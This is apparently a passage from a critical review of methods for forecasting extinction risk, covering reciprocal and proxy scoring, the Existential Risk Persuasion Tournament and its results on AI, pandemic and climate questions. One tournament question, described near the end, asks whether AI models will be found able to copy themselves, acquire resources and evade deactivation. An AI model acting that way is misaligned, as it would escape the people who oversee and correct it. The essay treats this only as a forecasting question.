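The argument has a bigger gap when applied to the scoring rule they recommend, which compares forecasts with a median. If everyone in two teams of 12 except Anna says 0, both medians are 0, so the others get perfect scores and Anna's work only worsens her own score. If the rule used the mean instead, Anna would raise her team's mean to about 42 million. The other team would then do best to say 42 million, Anna's teammates would want to match them, and further rounds of this reasoning would bring everyone up to her 500 million. Karger and colleagues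 chose the median so that a few outliers couldn't distort the results, but it also prevents a few honest forecasters from shifting a consensus among people who haven't done the work.

The assumption that forecasters who work hard will converge is especially doubtful for extinction. Two people can study the subject for years and still disagree by a factor of ten, and each then has to guess which view is more common in the other group.

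### When forecasters also care about the truth

Karger and colleagues also give a model in which forecasters value both truth and agreement. Each forecaster chooses an effort e, receives a noisy signal of the true value θ, and submits a forecast f. Her utility is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α measures how much she cares about being right, π is the strength of the reward for agreement, and C(e) is the cost of effort. The signal is correct on average and has a variance of 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

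f = (α × expected θ + π × expected f̄) / (α + π)

A forecaster who has only her own signal takes it as her best estimate of the truth. If the others report their signals, it is also her best estimate of their average, so she reports it.

This result holds only if the forecasters care at least slightly about the truth. If α were zero, they could all add 10 million to their signals and agree just as well. When α is positive, each wants to exaggerate a little less than the others, so the only stable outcome is that no one exaggerates.

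In the model, the prize should also increase effort. If everyone reports honestly, the expected penalty is (α + π)/e, so a larger π makes precision more valuable. When the cost of effort is proportional to e, quadrupling α + π doubles effort.

But a larger prize also makes forecasters give more weight to what they expect others to say. If π is nine times α, the forecaster who believes 10% and expects the others to say 2% reports 2.8%. The model avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone's signal is unbiased and that nobody starts with any idea of the answer.

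Suppose instead that everyone has read a published estimate of 100 million pandemic deaths and considers it as reliable as their own signal. A forecaster whose signal is 500 million now believes 300 million. She expects other people's signals to average 300 million, but they will also take the published estimate into account, so she expects them to report about 200 million. If they all reason this way and lower their reports, she should report 150 million, then 125 million, and so on down to 100 million. Only a wish to be right would keep her report above the published figure. The player who types "lynx" reasons the same way. Lehmann cites a theoretical result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen that output agreement can elicit common knowledge at best.

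### Private information, bias, laziness and collusion

Karger and colleagues address the problem of private information by using large teams whose members share what they find. If each member of a 50-person team independently has a 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read the article can then expect the other team to know about it.

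This calculation depends heavily on the members' chances of finding the article being independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the article is in a language nobody on the other team reads, and otherwise each member has a 20% chance of finding it. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, but the team misses the article about half the time. Smaller teams also miss it more often, and a team of 12 would do so 28% of the time even with independence. Whoever finds the article still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

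A forecaster might also adjust her answer because she expects the other group to be biased. The paper argues that this is a losing strategy because superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, proved well calibrated on a wide range of questions. This is a good answer for elections and economic data, but no one has a record on extinction. A forecaster may suspect that people who won earlier tournaments by predicting against dramatic change will do the same here. If she is right, the method pays her to match their mistaken forecast instead of reporting her own.

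To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges reward good written reasoning. These measures could also help on extinction questions, since judges can spot a careless argument without knowing the outcome. But rewards would then depend partly on the judges' own views about what makes a good argument.

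Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number. The proposed defences are anonymous teams, monitoring, and comparing each forecast with those of several teams or of randomly chosen people. But forecasters can coordinate without contact, because a well-known published estimate gives them an obvious number to choose.

Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which participants repeatedly played a game that paid them according to each other's reports. They soon settled on false reports that paid more, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. Cheating was unusually easy because participants had only two possible reports and many rounds in which to learn. Telling the truth also took no research. Extinction forecasting differs on each of these points, so the experiment mainly shows that people can find the dishonest equilibria that the theory predicts.

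### A test on questions with answers

In their first study, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave inconsistent answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity they gave five percentiles, from the 5th (the value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below) to the 95th.

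The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the Brier condition, the five people whose forecasts best matched the outcomes each won $100. In the reciprocal condition, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control condition, five people won $100 each by lottery. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

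The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle estimate, standardised against the control group. Lower numbers are better. A second measure used all five percentiles.

| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
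| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and the reciprocal group beat the control group (p = 0.001). The evidence for this advantage is weaker in average errors, which depend more on people who were badly wrong. On that measure, the reciprocal group beat the control group by 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.07.

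The Brier group did better on the second measure (p = 0.03), but this measure adds the squared gaps between each percentile and the outcome, so it favours people who put all five percentiles close together, even when they are very uncertain. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may account for some of its lead.

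It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the control group came from the scoring. The researchers asked the control group to answer as if they were chatting with friends, but they warned the reciprocal group about overconfidence and told them the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. That advice resembles the intimidation method, and it might have worked with any scoring rule.

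Lehmann's main criticism is that the participants were ordinary survey-takers predicting a panel of experts, not one another, and had good reason to think the panel knew better than they did. Lehmann therefore considers the experiment closer to a test of proxy scoring than of reciprocal scoring, and doubts the result would hold for skilled forecasters, who may be better at colluding.

The panel also had its own incentive to be accurate. According to the paper's methods section, prizes went to the superforecasters with the best Brier scores, although participants read in their instructions that superforecasters would be scored on how well they matched each other. Either way, participants were predicting forecasts that could soon be checked against outcomes. On an extinction question, the organiser can't pay the panel for accuracy either. The panel would have to predict another panel's forecasts,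 and that panel would face the same problem.

### Forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies

The second study used the method on questions that nobody could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths, first as things stood and then assuming the government immediately introduced a particular policy. They considered 11 individual policies and two bundles of policies. The difference between the two forecasts was the estimated effect. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

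After two weeks, the teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both teams expected the most from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which the typical forecaster thought would save about 48,000 lives that year. They ranked a $20 billion vaccine prize last and expected it to have no effect in 2020.

Karger and colleagues take the teams' agreement as a sign that the method gives stable answers, and it does rule out pure guesswork. But the teams were paid to agree and drew on the same published models and news, so they could have agreed on a wrong answer.

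Nobody could observe what would have happened under each policy. Later research supported some of the forecasters' rankings, such as the small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked first among the individual policies. Karger and colleagues reply that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real American ones. If so, the later studies are also less useful as a check where they agree with the forecasters.

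The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by 29 September. This shows that teams' forecasts can be highly correlated and still be far off about the overall level, which matters most in an extinction forecast. Reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error, since a single pandemic can surprise good forecasters.

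Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by an average of 15%. Four respondents cited suspected bias in the other team, and three cited information that the other team might not have. Seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. The deviations were modest, but the forecasters had plenty of shared data on this subject.

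### Rare events and AI forecasters

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. In several experiments, participants did barely better than chance at the underlying task, so there was little accuracy for any incentive to improve.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) ran one of the better tests that Lehmann describes, and fully explained the payments to participants. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could do a tedious extra task to draw a marble from the true box. Those who bet on the correct answer did the most extra work, followed by those who bet on other participants' answers, and then those on fixed pay. So rewards for predicting peers can motivate research, though perhaps less strongly than rewards for being right.

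Atanasov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Low-Probability Judgments*, tested proxy scoring on unlikely events. According to Lehmann, it made forecasts significantly more accurate than offering no incentive did, and it performed about as well as the Brier score. This is the most relevant result for extinction, but measuring accuracy requires a known answer. The study therefore addresses the rarity of extinction, but not the fact that there is no case in which a forecaster could have learned from being wrong.

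Proxy scores can also help identify skilled forecasters sooner. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter post by a participant in the original superforecasting project, estimates that separating skill from luck requires around 100 questions, which took that project nine months. Lehmann discusses a 2023 study by Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock that scored forecasts against outcomes on settled questions and against other people's forecasts on open ones. The combined scores predicted forecasters' future accuracy better than past records alone, but the proxy scores were very informative in one dataset and barely informative in another.

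Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, applied the idea to AI language models by scoring each model's forecasts against a combination of the other models' forecasts. These scores correlated strongly with Brier scores and predicted future performance almost as well. Because the forecasts already existed, the study shows that proxy scores can measure skill, but not that they would encourage anyone to be honest or work harder.

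The results depended heavily on how the forecasts were combined. Simple means and medians could perform poorly, which is a problem for reciprocal scoring because it relies on a median. Hege and Kutyniok got consistently strong results by averaging the logarithms of the odds and then extremising, which means pushing the result further from 50%. For forecasts of 1%, 2% and 10%, the median is 2% and the log-odds average is about 2.8%. Multiplying that average log-odds by 1.5 lowers the probability to about 0.5%. On ordinary questions, researchers can choose the multiplier that brings forecasts closest to the outcomes. For extinction, they would have to use a multiplier chosen on other questions, and that choice alone could change the target by a factor of five or more.

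## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its critics

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) combined several of these repairs in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people. According to the most detailed account, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change, though some FRI publications reverse the two numbers.

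Every participant forecast the chance of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection from a list of 45 shorter-run questions. Catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their answers after discussion. In the third stage, FRI combined superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

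In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, explained the rewards. FRI set aside grant money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to participants whose short-run forecasts proved accurate under a proper scoring rule. On long-run questions, participants stated their own belief and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but only their predictions of these groups' answers were rewarded. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. When recruiting, the organisers promised each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

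FRI has sometimes described the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but only the predictions of other people's answers were. The published medians for 2100 are of participants' own beliefs, which they were not paid for. Asking for the two answers separately solves one problem with reciprocal scoring, since someone who believes 10% and expects the others to say 2% can write down both numbers. An unpaid belief also gives the forecaster no financial incentive to answer zero, because their payment is the same whatever happens. But participants had no financial reason to work on their own estimate, except where the work also helped them to predict others or write a better explanation. If the 2030 bonuses cover extinction by 2030, the original problem returns, because anyone alive to collect one will have done best by answering zero.

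### The estimates for 2100

The median superforecaster gave extinction a 1% chance and the median expert 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For each particular cause, the expert column below shows the median forecast among specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
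| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The agreement on natural causes is evidence that experts don't simply inflate every small probability, since they would have done so here too. Karger attributes the agreement to the historical record, which gives both groups roughly the same base rate for asteroids but none for AI.

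It is unclear how much the absolute numbers mean. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. When it showed them the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million. The first estimate of total extinction risk was therefore 750,000 times the second. By comparison, a reward weight of 0.1 would lower a 5% report only to about 0.5%. The second answers aren't necessarily better, because when the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list of examples, several people just picked the smallest one left.

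FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or experts by the time of the interview. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that even an effect hundreds of times smaller would change the estimates enormously.

The tournament's main report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), describes large disagreements and minimal convergence. The clearest movement was on extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38% and AI experts from 6% to 3%, which cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio between the two forecasts fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger puts little weight on even this change. It is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent,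 but they hardly were, since the participants had spent months arguing in teams. News about AI safety may also have moved the experts more than the superforecasters did.

Dropouts make the change harder to interpret. A commenter on FRI's announcement put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the expert median could fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring how beliefs changed, but is less worried about the final medians, because those who stayed changed their forecasts very little and those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs much either.

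### Why good predictors of others gave low estimates

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, thought extinction less likely. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the XPT forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers, reports that the fifth of superforecasters with the highest intersubjective accuracy put extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth with the lowest put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

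Clancy suggests that people who can say what their opponents believe plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, so their low estimates deserve extra weight. Studies of proxy scores on ordinary questions offer some support for this, since agreement with the crowd can be a sign of skill on those questions.

But the pattern could also arise without any skill. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose every participant gave their own belief as their prediction for both groups, whose medians were 1% and 6%. Someone who believes 2% would miss by 1 and 4 percentage points, while someone who believes 30% would miss by 29 and 24, so the first person would look far more perceptive. If the score counts errors in percentage points, a low guess can't miss by much, since even a participant who considered extinction impossible would be off by only 1 and 6.

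Familiarity also seems to have affected intersubjective accuracy. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their friends would say about extinction without knowing more about extinction.

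A fairer test would take people who hold the same belief about extinction and check whether the better predictors among them are also more accurate on questions with known answers. Without such a test, the low estimates of the top fifth are weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Why the arguments changed so few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the lack of convergence. Four months of discussion should have changed the forecasts of people who were methodically weighing each other's evidence. The lack of convergence is less surprising if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on distant questions, where embarrassing feedback about their accuracy was a long way off.

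Their evidence is that participants who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones, and that these participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Both findings fit the explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2050s can make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without contradiction. Karger similarly says in the interview that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. People also tend to assume that others share their views, which would produce the second finding even if they got feedback every week.

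Confirmation-seeking would let forecasts drift towards either extreme, depending on where a person starts, whereas a reward that nobody can collect after extinction pushes every forecast down. Sceptics can look for confirmation as easily as believers, so if this explanation is right, it casts doubt on the 0.1% forecasts as well as the 30% ones. The XPT paid nothing for long-run beliefs, so forecasters lacked the strongest financial reason to lower them, but their beliefs could easily drift in this way.

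People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This could mean that general optimism or pessimism drives the forecasts. Karger prefers the explanation that people disagree about how fragile the world is, since a fragile world is in more danger from everything. Advances in AI might also make biological attacks easier, which would link the risks directly. Karger concedes that the XPT data can't separate these two explanations from general optimism or pessimism.

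FRI ran a follow-up to find out whether better discussion would help, using 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The worried group put the relevant risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgment, came to understand each other's arguments well, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

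Nor did they expect events to settle the matter soon. Of the gap of about 25 percentage points, the best short-run question would close only about one point in expectation by 2030. Another of their questions shows why. It asks whether an independent evaluator will conclude by 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics said that a "yes" would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. To average 0.1%, their estimate after a "no" would have to be

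(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

so 99 times out of 100 the answer would leave them almost exactly where they started.

The two groups were much closer over a longer period. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause one of a broader set of terrible outcomes within 1,000 years, including extinction and the loss of half the population. The sceptics put it at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the disagreement about this century may therefore be about timing.

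### Fading effort and a self-selected sample

Comments by several participants on FRI's announcement suggest that the original discussions often lacked substance. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waited for teammates to respond, often for more than a week, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. To this participant, most teammates' notes seemed hastily written, and the dozen mostly anonymous usernames never felt like a team. Another doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed adequately in comment threads and kept wishing for calls.

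Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, says that some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". The reply to the criticism is that one can always say experts should have spent longer on a question, and that the XPT got more engagement from them than earlier studies of these risks. This is a good defence of the XPT compared with those studies, but it gives less reason to trust the median forecasts, since a participant could stop thinking about extinction after the first week without losing any money on the published forecast. Karger would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates more.

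A reader of the main report noticed that the briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may also have influenced the answers. Reciprocal scoring can make forecasters more likely to answer near such figures. The experts' medians for extinction from AI, 6% at the start and 3% at the end, are suspiciously close to 5%.

The sample was also far from random. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people make preventing extinction a priority. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, drawn from about 500 applicants who were willing to give four months to the project. But selection may also have lowered the experts' estimates, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't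 take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and their absence would make the superforecasters' median too high.

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, had outside reviewers assess the main report. Its staff later used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare that version with the 2025 journal article. According to this comparison, some revisions might reflect the reviewers' comments, but the researchers had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference. The staff acknowledged that the reviewers or the model might be wrong and invited the researchers to respond. The request for more statistics seems reasonable, because much of the argument over convergence depends on whether a halved median among a shrinking group of experts is meaningful.

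### What the first 38 answers revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was still not enough to beat extending the trend.

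Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
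| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. This greatly overstates the evidence, because the same rapid progress in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

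The superforecasters did better on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In all these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI. The two groups disagree about whether the climate results or the AI results are the better guide to extinction.

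The superforecasters have underestimated AI, but their own answers imply that correcting for this would raise their estimate of AI risk only modestly. Even if they became certain of very capable AI, they would stay well below the experts. Among the superforecasters who replied to a survey after the tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% in the tournament. It rose to 1% when the survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. For the experts who replied, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

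FRI also found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts somewhat against Clancy's reading of intersubjective accuracy. If predicting others well were a sign of general forecasting skill, and that skill led to low estimates of risk, the people with the best short-run scores should have given lower estimates too.

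A correlation near zero could also come from noise, since it may take 100 or so questions to separate skill from luck. The tournament had only 38, and many participants answered only some of them. But more questions of the same kind might not help. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, an FRI post, describes the same problem with experts and superforecasters, who often agreed on the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to predict.

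Short-run records are therefore a poor basis for choosing between 1% and 6%. There is little other evidence. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use such numbers at all. Karger would still use them, but to test other conclusions. If a policy looks worthwhile at both 0.3% and 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter, but if it looks worthwhile at only one, nobody should be confident about it. Clancy's results depended heavily on which group's forecasts went into the model.

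The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The groups disagreed on at least one of them, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.
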